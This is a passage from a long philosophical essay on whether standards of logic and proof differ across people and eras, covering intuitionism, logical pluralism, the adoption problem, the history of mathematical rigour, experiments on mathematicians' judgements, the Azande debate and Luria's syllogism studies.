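If log₂ 9 were a ratio *m*/*n* of positive whole numbers, 2^*m* would equal 9^*n*. But 2^*m* is even and 9^*n* is odd, so log₂ 9 is irrational. Intuitionists accept this step, although it works by deriving a contradiction, because "irrational" means "not rational" and that is how they prove a negative statement. (A result that Rodion Kuzmin published in 1930 implies that *r* is in fact irrational.)

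Mathematicians arguing about rigour accuse each other of leaving out steps, but neither side does so here. The two sides differ partly in purpose. A programmer who wants to compute an example has reason to ask for the constructive proof, even if the proof by cases leaves no doubt that an example exists. Brouwer went further and denied that the proof by cases established the theorem.

### Carnap's tolerance and Quine's reply

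Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, wrote in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934) that "in logic there are no morals". He meant that everyone may build whatever logic they like, provided they state its rules clearly, and he called this the *principle of tolerance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* traces the principle to Carnap's view of meaning. He held that choosing rules of inference gives words such as "or" and "not" their meaning, so the rules can't be wrong for those words. People usually suppose instead that the words have meanings first, and that these determine which inferences are correct.

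Carnap later called a language with its rules a *linguistic framework*. The rules of the arithmetic framework settle whether there is a prime number between 10 and 20, but whether to use that framework is a practical question about how well it serves its users. Carnap could therefore say that the proof by cases is correct in the classical framework and incorrect in the intuitionist one, and that mathematicians should work in whichever they find more useful. Michael Friedman has since used the idea of a linguistic framework in an account of scientific revolutions.

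In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to test the idea that rules alone can give a word its meaning. Its rules allow one to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone can therefore infer "snow is white tonk the Moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white", and then infer "the Moon is made of cheese". The same two steps lead from any statement to any other. Carnap can reply that a language with "tonk" is permissible but useless. Still, its users chose only the two rules, and had no choice about what followed from them.

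The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected on different grounds, arguing that someone who rejects the central laws of negation is no longer talking about negation, so changing the logic changes the subject. He wrote that in a dispute between someone who rejects these laws and someone who accepts them, "neither party knows what he is talking about". If he is right, the intuitionist and the classical mathematician do not contradict each other, because they mean different things by "or", "not" and "there is".

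Susan Haack answered Quine with an example from the logician Gerhard Gentzen, whose formal systems for classical logic and its weaker rival have the same rules for "and", "or" and "not". The systems differ only in whether a step may list several alternative conclusions at once. This difference doesn't involve any of those words, so it is hard to explain as a change in what they mean. Field grants that meanings may change but denies that this ends the disagreement. J. J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford may have meant different things by "electron", but their theories still conflicted.

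Quine's diagnosis is partly right for the theorem about irrational numbers. Both sides agree that the argument by cases refutes the claim that no such pair exists. They disagree about whether that is enough to say that one does. Clearer vocabulary would remove some of the conflict, but it would not settle whether mathematicians should ever accept an existence proof that gives no construction.

### Several correct logics

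Beall and Restall (2005) defend logical pluralism, the view that there is more than one genuine relation of logical consequence. They start from a single schema, on which an argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true in every *case* in which its premises are true. "Case" can mean different things, and each acceptable meaning yields a logic.

- Classical logic uses complete and consistent models, in which every statement is either true or false and none is both.
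- Intuitionistic logic uses stages of a construction. At some stages people may have established neither a statement nor its negation.
- Relevant logic uses situations, which can be incomplete or inconsistent. It rejects the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything.

Beall and Restall's schema admits only logics in which valid arguments hold necessarily and because of their form, and in which anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion goes wrong. Their view is not epistemic relativism, because once someone has specified the cases, whether an argument is valid over them does not depend on which logic anyone accepts.

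Stephen Read doubts that the logics can remain equals when people use them. Suppose we know that A is true, and B follows from A in one correct logic but not in another. If the stronger logic never leads from truth to falsehood, we should conclude that B is true, even though B does not follow in the weaker one. Applied to the two proofs, Read's argument implies that a pluralist who accepts classical logic has to accept the theorem once the proof by cases is complete. Intuitionistic logic is still useful for keeping track of which theorems come with a construction, but that is a separate purpose and does not challenge the classical result.

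Field defends a pluralism that comes closer to relativism. He thinks people assess logical norms by how well those norms promote their goals in reasoning. In his view, these goals compete, and there is often no fact about which logic serves them best. But he thinks people can argue rationally about which logic to use, and that some logics do badly by any sensible weighting of the goals.

### Logic as a theory open to evidence

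Quine also held, in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), that evidence could lead people to revise any belief, including beliefs about logic. His successors, among them Ole Hjortland, Graham Priest and Timothy Williamson, are known as *anti-exceptionalists* because they think logic is no exception to the methods of science. They compare logics by fit with the data, simplicity and explanatory power.

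The method has led Priest and Williamson to different logics. Priest gives great weight to the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He concludes that it is both, and recommends a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Williamson defends classical logic, partly because it is strong and simple and has served mathematics and science well, and prefers to look for the fault in the assumptions about truth that generate the paradox.

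Their dispute raises what Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, call the background-logic problem. Working out which logic the evidence favours requires reasoning, which seems to presuppose a logic. If each side used its own logic, each might conclude that the evidence favours it. The problem is real but easy to exaggerate, because much of the comparison, such as judging whether a theory is needlessly complicated, is not deduction. Where Priest and Williamson do need to deduce something, they can often use only rules that both accept.

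### Whether a community can adopt its logic

A story Lewis Carroll published in 1895 raises a problem for the idea that logic is a convention, which a community might have adopted by agreeing to some principles and then reasoning according to them. Achilles asks a Tortoise to accept that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but does not yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever without changing this, because the Tortoise lacks the practice of inferring.

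Quine used a similar regress in 1936 against the theory that logic is true by convention. As Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) explain, Saul Kripke is supposed to have extended it to the adoption of new logical principles. In lectures from 1974, Kripke was responding to Hilary Putnam's proposal to adopt a non-classical logic to solve problems in quantum mechanics. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, later named this the *adoption problem*. Adopting a principle, in this sense, means accepting it and beginning to infer by it because of that acceptance.

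Imagine someone who believes that all ravens are black but cannot infer that any particular raven is. We tell this person that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and they sincerely agree. We then tell them that a closed box contains a raven, but they still can't infer that the raven is black. To use the new principle, they would first have to see that it applies to "All ravens are black". But the principle is itself a universal statement, so applying it requires the kind of inference they cannot make, and anyone who could make that inference would not need to adopt the principle.

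The philosophers who reply disagree about which part of this story to give up:

- Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill. Being told the rule is not enough, but a coach could train the person until they drew the right conclusions alone. Williamson likewise thinks that people who accept a new logic gradually develop dispositions to infer by it.
- Corine Besson argues that a person needs only to recognise patterns and substitute terms into them, which she does not count as logical inference. Cohnitz and Nicolai think that anyone who speaks a language and makes basic inferences already has the skills required.
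- Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, reject the assumption that people must use an accepted principle as a premise. They still conclude that some principles are impossible to adopt, because nobody can understand a statement of them without already grasping the logical words they govern.

Nava (2025) gives the most detailed solution in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, which compares adoption to learning how the knight moves in chess. A beginner recalls the rule and works out each move in several steps. After enough practice she sees at a glance where the knight can go, and only then can she use the rule itself. Nava finds that this learning relies on six kinds of inference, including modus ponens and the step from a universal statement to an instance, but that the learner can manage with restricted versions. Someone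 who could apply modus ponens only to simple conditionals could use that ability, together with a statement of the full rule, to learn to apply it to complicated ones.

Nava concedes that a person with no version of these rules at all could not begin. But he points out, as do Cohnitz and Nicolai, that nearly all serious proposals from logicians ask people to drop or restrict a rule they already use. An intuitionist who gives up excluded middle only has to stop making an old inference, not learn a new one.

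The adoption problem therefore rules out a community that acquired all its reasoning by deciding which principles to accept. It allows that people who already reason could revise part of how they do so, and that children could pick up inferences through training and immersion without accepting any principle. It also doesn't show that all communities reason alike. Whether the Azande of Central Africa follow a different logic, for instance, is a question for anthropologists. Boyd (2022), in *The Adoption Problem and Relativism about Logic*, uses an analogue of the problem to argue against relativists, who do seem to need an answer to it. If an inference is valid only according to a system, someone has to work out what the system permits, and doing so already requires inference.

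### What the rival logics have in common

This table gives rules that some well-known logics reject as general laws, with a typical reason for each.

| Logic | Rule it gives up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitionistic | "A or not-A"; from "not not-A", infer A | A proof should supply a construction |
| Strong Kleene | "A or not-A" | Statements about things that don't exist may be neither true nor false |
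| Logic of Paradox | Modus ponens; from "A or B" and "not-A", infer B | "This sentence is false" may be both true and false |
| Subvaluationist | From A and B taken separately, infer "A and B" | Words such as "heap" have no sharp boundary |
| Free | From "everything is F", infer "*a* is F" for every name *a* | Names such as "Pegasus" refer to nothing |

The Logic of Paradox rejects so much because it allows a statement to be both true and false. Suppose A is both and B is only false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not-A" is true because A is false, but B is not true, so B does not follow from them. Modus ponens fails for the same reason if "if A then B" means "not-A or B".

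All five logics let one infer A from A, and A from "A and B". Priest thinks the inference from "A and B" is safe because of what "and" means. Gillian Russell, who has explored the view that no logic is correct, questions even the inference from A to A. She imagines a sentence that is true when it is a premise and false when it is a conclusion, rather like "This sentence is a premise". Critics answer that such an argument equivocates, and they seem to be right. The sentence expresses a different claim in each position, so the conclusion does not repeat the premise.

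The small common core is weak evidence for a universal logic, because logicians may decline to call a system a logic if it lacks these rules, and rules this minimal could not settle a real dispute anyway. It is equally weak evidence that rivals have no neutral standard. The core shrinks with every new logic proposed, but a neutral standard for a particular dispute need only be shared by the people in it. Classical and intuitionist mathematicians share every rule of intuitionistic logic, including modus ponens, and those rules were enough for the proof with log₂ 9.

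Logicians who reject a rule as a general law still use it where its exceptions do not arise. An intuitionist will accept that 91 is either prime or not, since anyone can check. A defender of the Logic of Paradox who knows that the keys are in one of two drawers, and finds the top one empty, will open the bottom one.

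## How standards of mathematical proof have changed

Two mathematicians can accept the same logic and still disagree about whether an argument is a proof. A published proof leaves out many steps, so its readers have to trust the methods behind them. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have changed their minds about which methods to trust. Mathematics is a good test of the claim that standards of reasoning vary, because people least expect them to vary in proofs.

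### Euler's sum

In the 1730s the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler found the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, where the denominators are the square numbers. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, sets out his argument, which starts from a fact about polynomials. If a polynomial in *u* has constant term 1, then the coefficient of *u*, with its sign changed, is the sum of the reciprocals of the roots. With two roots *a* and *b*, for example,

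(1 − *u*/*a*)(1 − *u*/*b*) = 1 − (1/*a* + 1/*b*)*u* + *u*²/(*ab*).

Euler applied this to the infinite series for the sine function, sin *x* = *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − …. Setting the series equal to zero, dividing by *x* and writing *u* for *x*² gives

1 − *u*/6 + *u*²/120 − … = 0.

Since sin *x* is zero when *x* is π, 2π, 3π and so on, the roots of this equation are π², 4π², 9π² and so on. If the fact about polynomials holds here too, then

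1/6 = 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + …,

and multiplying by π² shows that Euler's sum is π²/6, or about 1.645.

The answer is right, but an infinite series is not a polynomial, and the rule about roots can fail for it. Multiplying the series by the exponential function e^*u* = 1 + *u* + …, which is never zero, keeps the same roots and constant term but changes the coefficient of *u* from −1/6 to 5/6. The same reasoning would then make Euler's sum −5π²/6, which is impossible because every term is positive.

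Euler could check his answer by adding terms, and the first thousand come to about 1.644. Other mathematicians objected that he might have overlooked some imaginary roots, and he published further proofs within a decade. According to Grabiner, eighteenth-century mathematicians usually got the right results, partly because they worked with well-behaved functions, many of them from physics, and partly because the best of them knew which methods to avoid. They discussed foundations in introductions and popular books, but rarely in research papers.

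### From Cauchy to Weierstrass

In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the way mathematicians calculated rates of change. To find how fast *x*² grows, they increased *x* by a small amount *h* and divided the change in *x*² by *h*:

((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²)/*h* = 2*x* + *h*.

They then let *h* vanish and gave the answer as 2*x*. Berkeley objected that they could not divide by *h* if it was zero, or discard it if it was not. He was right, but Grabiner finds that his objection led few leading mathematicians to spend much time on the problem. By 1800 mathematicians had other reasons to care about foundations. Some thought the old methods were running out of new results, and many now earned a living teaching students of science and engineering, to whom they had to explain the basic concepts.

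Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) gives a simpler history, in which casual reasoning caused a "plague of problems" that rigour solved. Grabiner's account fits the years before 1800 better, since the old methods had caused few errors by then. Problems arose in the early nineteenth century, when Joseph Fourier began to represent functions with sudden jumps as infinite sums of sines and cosines.

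Augustin-Louis Cauchy published his lectures at the École Polytechnique in Paris as *Cours d'analyse* in 1821. He refused to assume that what works for finite expressions also works for infinite ones, so he proved Euler's result again by calculating how far the sum of the first *m* terms could be from π²/6. In modern notation, he showed that this sum lies between

(π²/6) × 2*m*(2*m* − 1)/(2*m* + 1)² and (π²/6) × 2*m*(2*m* + 2)/(2*m* + 1)².

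As *m* grows, both fractions approach 1, so the sum has to approach π²/6.

The same book contains a theorem that most mathematicians now consider false as he stated it. A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. Cauchy claimed that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. A series close to Abel's example is

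sin *x* + ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* + ….

Every term is continuous. At *x* = 0 every term is zero, so the sum is zero, but for *x* just above zero the sum is close to π/2.

At any fixed *x*, the error from stopping after *n* terms shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But the closer *x* is to zero, the more terms it takes. Cauchy himself calculated in 1853 that at *x* = 1/*n* the error after *n* terms stays near 0.62, however large *n* is. Mathematicians now distinguish two kinds of convergence:

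- A series converges *pointwise* if, for every *x* and every ε > 0, there is a number *N* such that the error at *x* is below ε after any more than *N* terms.
- It converges *uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, there is a single *N* that works for every *x*.

Cauchy's theorem is true for series that converge uniformly, but the sine series converges only pointwise. In 1847, Philipp Seidel identified the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof. Grabiner points out that phrases such as "for all" did not distinguish the two kinds of convergence, and that in the 1820s nobody could have known how much the difference mattered.

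Historians still dispute whether Cauchy's 1821 sum theorem was a mistake. In 1853 he restated it with the condition that the error "always" becomes infinitely small, and argued that Abel's sine series does not meet this condition. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017) argues that he allowed *x* to take infinitely small values as well as ordinary ones, and that the series fails the condition at such values. The paper leaves open whether he had meant the same in 1821. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* credits the philosopher Imre Lakatos with tracing the confusion to different conceptions of the continuum, the range of values that *x* can take. If that is right, Abel and Cauchy disagreed more about what the theorem meant than about what counts as a proof.

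The German mathematician Karl Weierstrass, who lectured in Berlin, did without infinitely small quantities. In the form students now learn, *f*(*x*) has the limit *L* as *x* approaches *a* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

|*f*(*x*) − *L*| < ε whenever 0 < |*x* − *a*| < δ.

This definition answers Berkeley's objection. The ratio 2*x* + *h* differs from 2*x* by the size of *h*, so it is within ε of 2*x* whenever that size is less than ε but not zero. Nobody has to divide by zero or discard *h*. Grabiner shows that Cauchy already used such inequalities in his proofs, although he defined a limit in words and took some facts about the real numbers for granted. Infinitesimals also turned out to be defensible. In the early 1960s Abraham Robinson built a number system that contains them and allows proofs as rigorous as those based on Weierstrass's definition.

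### Speculation and understanding

Other branches of mathematics became rigorous later. From the 1880s to the 1930s, an Italian school led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations, and relied heavily on geometric intuition. In 1904 Enriques published a proof of an important theorem about surfaces. Severi later found a gap in the proof, and the two argued for decades over how to repair it, although Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem by other methods in 1910.

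Jaffe and Quinn write that the Italian school of algebraic geometry "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation". The historian Jeremy Gray, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agrees that it declined but traces the view that it lacked rigour to a later mathematician, Oscar Zariski. Zariski also asked new questions, such as what happens when the coordinates come from unfamiliar number systems. Pictures of ordinary surfaces are a poor guide to these problems, so the problems gave mathematicians a reason to demand more explicit proofs.

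Jaffe and Quinn were worried about their own time, when physicists such as Edward Witten were predicting mathematical results without proving them. They compared rigorous proof to experiment in the natural sciences, because both test speculation and often produce new information. They accepted speculation as long as authors labeled it. An author without a complete proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and should leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proof. They argued that without such rules, an unproved claim can stop others from working on a problem. In 1973 two Russian mathematicians announced a result that Jaffe was trying to prove with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. When no proof had appeared after two years, the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. The Russians later withdrew their announcement.

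Gray thought labels would not help with honest mistakes, because a flawed argument may convince both the author and the referee. Michael Atiyah, another respondent, called the proposal too authoritarian. He pointed out that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty, but mathematicians still honoured Hodge for the idea after others repaired the proof. Neither Gray nor Atiyah claimed that a faulty proof is good enough. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn added that a style of work that harms mathematics may be entirely appropriate in physics, which makes the standard depend on the purpose of the work.

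One of their cautionary tales was William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces. They said he had never fully published the proof and that his claim had become a roadblock for many researchers. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematics aims at human understanding, and that proofs are only part of this. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts the reverse was true. He concluded that proofs depend heavily on their audience. He also thought that specialists are not very good at checking formal details, and that mathematical knowledge is reliable mainly because they think critically about each other's ideas.

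Thurston said he did not want to weaken the standard of proof, so philosophers should be careful about quoting him as evidence against fixed standards. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) also points out that he was defending his own work, which readers often forget. The topologists and analysts he described needed different explanations of the same theorems because they knew different things.

### Proofs that no one can check by hand

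The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. The computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, which meant that no map needs five colours.

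In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer proof of the four colour theorem changed the concept of proof, because no human could survey it and mathematicians had to trust something like an experiment. But mathematicians were already trusting proofs that no single reader could check. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, was the work of a large informal team, and Jaffe and Quinn give an estimate of 15,000 journal pages for it. Thurston thought the controversy over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. He thought mathematicians were disappointed because the calculation did not help them understand why four colours are enough.

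Doubts about correctness were more serious for the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write out every step in a formal language for a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each inference against fixed rules. His team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had completed a similar check of the four colour theorem in 2005.

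Hales answered the referees' doubt by showing that every step of his proof followed from the ones before. Mathematicians had long demanded this in principle but had seldom tried to do it in full, because it takes too long by hand. With a proof assistant, readers also no longer have to trust all the programs that searched for a proof, only a much smaller program that checks it.

Many mathematicians now use a proof assistant called Lean. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked its users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the argument and doubted that referees would examine every detail. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the check in 2022 and simplified part of the proof in the process.

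A successful check by a proof assistant shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Lean's main library, for example, defines 1/0 as 0, and someone who forgets this can write a statement that differs from the theorem they have in mind. Thurston warned in 1994 that choosing compatible definitions would be the hard part of formalizing mathematics. He correctly expected proof assistants to become everyday tools, though he considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being.

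By 2026, AI systems could write research proofs along with their Lean versions, so mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true before any of them understands why. For Thurston, the main work of understanding it would still remain. Scholze's experience suggests that formalizing a proof can help people understand it when they do it themselves.

### How mathematicians judge proofs in experiments

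For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident in their judgement. When the researchers showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

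The researchers conclude that mathematicians today have no single standard of validity. If those who accepted the argument had overlooked the flaw, more of them should have changed their answer when they saw it. They apparently thought that the flaw did not matter, or that a reader could easily repair it. But this was one argument, and people who share a standard can still disagree about a borderline case. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019), Weber and Czocher gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who showed strong agreement that the typical proofs were valid but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. The mathematicians regarded these two as unusual, and many realized that colleagues might judge them differently.

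Another set of experiments tested whether an author's reputation affects how persuasive an argument is. For *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos recruited 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates. Each participant read three arguments online and rated how persuasive they were from 0 to 100. The website named the source a random half of the time.

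| Argument | Source | Effect of naming the source |
|---|---|---|
| Informal argument about the digits of π | Timothy Gowers | Ratings rose by 8 points |
| Picture supporting a theorem about fixed points | J. E. Littlewood | Mathematicians' ratings rose by 17 points; students' ratings did not rise |
| Formal proof by induction | A textbook | No significant effect |

The formal proof received about 80 points with or without a name. A textbook might not impress a professional, so in a second experiment the researchers gave 71 American mathematicians a harder proof by the famous mathematician George Pólya. His name made no difference either. In a third experiment, the researchers asked 214 mathematicians to use only the information in the argument, but Gowers's and Littlewood's names still raised the ratings.

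Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that an author's name matters only when readers remain uncertain after reading the argument. Relying on the name can then be reasonable, because Littlewood's use of a picture is some evidence that a proof could replace it. If they are right, a formal proof can also make the author's reputation unnecessary, which an informal argument cannot do. But the experiments tested only short proofs, and readers of a proof hundreds of pages long may still have to rely on reputation.

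The students' reaction to the picture shows how people learn a standard. One student called proof by graph "a cardinal sin, as I have been taught". Researchers more often considered how easily someone could turn the picture into a proof. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos also found that both groups were more persuaded by a picture when text described it.

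### A new standard or a better way to meet an old one

In *Is Mathematical Truth Time-Dependent?* (1974), Grabiner calls the change between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries a revolution, in which mathematicians came to value clear definitions and rigorous proofs instead of powerful techniques and new results. On this reading, Euler had different aims from Weierstrass and achieved them superbly.

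Lakatos describes a more continuous process. Mathematicians propose a theorem and a proof, and someone finds a counterexample. They search the proof for the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates, and add it to the theorem as a condition. Uniform convergence entered mathematics this way. Each generation's proofs are then better than the previous generation's by a test both generations cared about, though nobody can be certain that the process has ended.

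The philosopher Philip Kitcher combines the two readings. He describes a mathematical practice as consisting of a language, the statements, questions and ways of reasoning that mathematicians accept, and their general views about mathematics, including what a proof should be. All of these can change. Kitcher thinks it was reasonable to use Euler's methods while they answered important questions, and to demand more rigour once its absence began to hold up research.

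Kitcher's view fits the evidence best. The methodological rules changed, since a journal today would reject Euler's first argument. Mathematicians also disagree about what they want from a proof besides the truth of its conclusion. Thurston wanted understanding, and intuitionists want a construction. But the rules changed largely for reasons that people on both sides could appreciate. Euler tried to answer his critics, and mathematicians could see that Abel's series was a problem for Cauchy's theorem without first accepting Weierstrass's definition. Anyone who adds up enough terms of the sine series will get 0 at *x* = 0 and about 1.57 at *x* = 0.01.

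## Whether people in different societies reason by different rules

Euler, Cauchy and Weierstrass belonged to one tradition, and the later ones had read the earlier ones. Comparing people who share no schools or books is a harder test of whether everyone reasons by the same rules. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using the example of one African people, the Azande, while psychologists have given the same problems to people in many countries.

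### Oracles and witches among the Azande

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of Central Africa in the late 1920s and published a book on their beliefs in 1937. The Azande could blame almost any misfortune, including any death, on a witch. In the book's chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, Evans-Pritchard wrote that witches as the Azande conceived them "clearly cannot exist". But he thought the belief gave the Azande a natural philosophy that explained misfortunes and prescribed responses to them.

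The Azande consulted the poison oracle to identify witches. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French 2011) describes the procedure. Someone mixes a red powder from a forest creeper with water, gives a dose to a chicken and asks a question. The chicken's survival or death is the answer. The result is then checked with a second chicken, which must survive if the first died and die if the first survived. Otherwise the verdict is contradictory, and the questioner needs a new test.

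The Azande therefore recognized when two verdicts contradicted each other and refused to act on them. Their check was weak, since a poison that killed half of all chickens at random would pass it half the time. They also noticed when the oracle made a false prediction. Evans-Pritchard, quoted in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), says they agreed that such a failure needed explaining. But they explained it by another mystical notion, such as witchcraft or a broken taboo, so the failure of one belief seemed to confirm another.

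Trust in the oracle is a real difference in epistemic standards. Evans-Pritchard remarked that the Azande consulted it in many situations where Europeans would weigh evidence or probabilities. A difference over what counts as evidence is not yet a difference in logic, though. The dispute about logic comes from Zande beliefs about heredity. (Zande is the singular and the adjective.) They held that witches carry a "witchcraft substance" in their bodies, which fathers pass to sons and mothers to daughters. French gives the resulting argument in a form used by the philosopher Richard Jennings, roughly as follows:

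1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
3. The members of a clan are related through the male line.
4. A certain man is a witch.
5. So every man in his clan is a witch.

Strictly, the argument also needs the assumption that a man can inherit the substance only from his father. It follows that a male witch's father was also a witch, as was every male ancestor back to the founder of the clan, and that all the founder's male descendants inherited the substance. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande "see the sense of this argument" but do not accept the conclusion. In practice they treated only a known witch's close paternal kinsmen as witches. He thought they had "no theoretical interest in the subject" and never had to face the problem in daily life.

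Zande beliefs about revenge contained another contradiction. When a man died, his family used magic to kill the witch responsible. But the dead witch's family also blamed his death on a witch and avenged it, so one death counted both as a punishment and as a crime. Families kept the names of their victims secret, which hid the problem from nearly everyone except the kings and princes, who knew the outcome of each case. Prince Gangura saw the contradiction too. When Evans-Pritchard asked him how he could accept both accounts of a death, he smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

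### What the Azande were doing with the argument

Peter Winch criticized Evans-Pritchard in a 1964 article. Lukes writes in *Synopsis of Winch* that Winch denied that Zande witchcraft is a theory meant to give a quasi-scientific understanding of the world. Winch therefore thought that a European who presses it to a contradiction has misunderstood it. He suggested that the rites express an attitude to misfortune and help people to go on living with neighbours they resent. Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, points out that Winch and Evans-Pritchard both thought the Azande could reason logically from their beliefs. They disagreed about Evans-Pritchard's claim that scientific explanations are superior because they agree with the facts.

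Winch rejected the extreme relativist view that a society can believe whatever it likes. He held that any form of rationality involves a demand for consistency, but that one has to study a people's wider life to learn what counts as consistent there. His reading suits the rituals of mourning and revenge better than the oracle. The Azande asked the oracle factual questions and checked its answers, and Evans-Pritchard reports that they insisted on proof that a magic worked before using it, so they were trying, at least in part, to find out what was true.

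The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor drew a more relativist conclusion. Bloor imagined a foreign anthropologist who reasons that murderers are people who deliberately kill, that bomber pilots deliberately kill, and that bomber pilots are therefore murderers. Most Europeans would follow the argument but reject its conclusion by distinguishing murder from killing in war. Bloor thought that the Azande protect witchcraft in the same way. He held that people everywhere have the same natural tendencies to infer, but that each society blocks inferences that threaten its institutions. Jennings (1989), in *Zande Logic and Western Logic*, likewise describes logic as the patterns of thought that a society selects from those that come naturally to people.

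Bloor's comparison is good, but it supports less than he wanted. Someone who distinguishes murder from killing in war has given up the premise that all deliberate killers are murderers. Rejecting a premise is an ordinary response to a valid argument with an unacceptable conclusion. The woman who finds the shop closed does the same when she stops trusting its website. Timm Triplett makes the same point in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?*, where he calls Zande logic "impeccably Aristotelian". French recounts that some Azande answered the argument by saying that witchcraft substance can be "cool" and inactive, and others by saying that only near relatives inherit it. They also had evidence against the conclusion, because they did not always find the substance when they examined bodies after death.

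Jennings objected that these replies came from individuals and were not established Zande doctrine. He may be right, but lacking an official solution is not the same as having a different logic. David Cooper did propose a different logic for the Azande, in which the premise about inheritance is indeterminate, neither true nor false. Merrilee Salmon answered that if "All Azande are witches" were indeterminate, "Not all Azande are witches" would be indeterminate too, but the Azande thought the second statement was plainly true.

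Roy Sorensen, in *Zande Sorites* (2014), compares the witchcraft argument to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but a single grain is not a heap. The witchcraft argument also proceeds by small steps, from one generation to the next. Philosophers have never agreed on which step in the paradox fails, and nobody infers from this that philosophers use a different logic. French adds that Zande beliefs about how witchcraft works were vague, like most people's beliefs about electricity, and that vague beliefs seldom contradict each other.

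All these readings depend on one man's fieldwork. Philosophers such as Boghossian still use the Azande to discuss relativism. The oracle is a better example for that purpose than the inheritance of witchcraft, because the Azande clearly followed different standards in trusting the oracle.

### The white bears of Novaya Zemlya

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tested reasoning more directly. Luria, in *The Making of Mind*, describes his expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, which he planned with Lev Vygotsky. Collective farms and new schools were changing the villages quickly, so he could compare people at different stages of the change:

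- illiterate women in remote villages
- illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves
- women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, most with hardly any training in reading
- collective-farm workers and organizers, many of them barely literate
- women at a teachers' school, after two or three years of study.

Luria's team held long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced their problems gradually, as riddles. The tasks included naming shapes, sorting objects and solving syllogisms, which are arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion. Some syllogisms concerned familiar things. For example, the researchers told people that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, and asked whether cotton could grow there. Other syllogisms could be solved only from the premises. In one, the researchers said that in the far north, where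 there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there were.

One villager, aged 37, answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the researcher repeated the problem, he said he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each locality has its own animals. He added that he would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear. When the researcher tried again, he replied, "Those who saw can tell, and those who didn't see can't say anything!" A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer, that "from your words" the bears are white.

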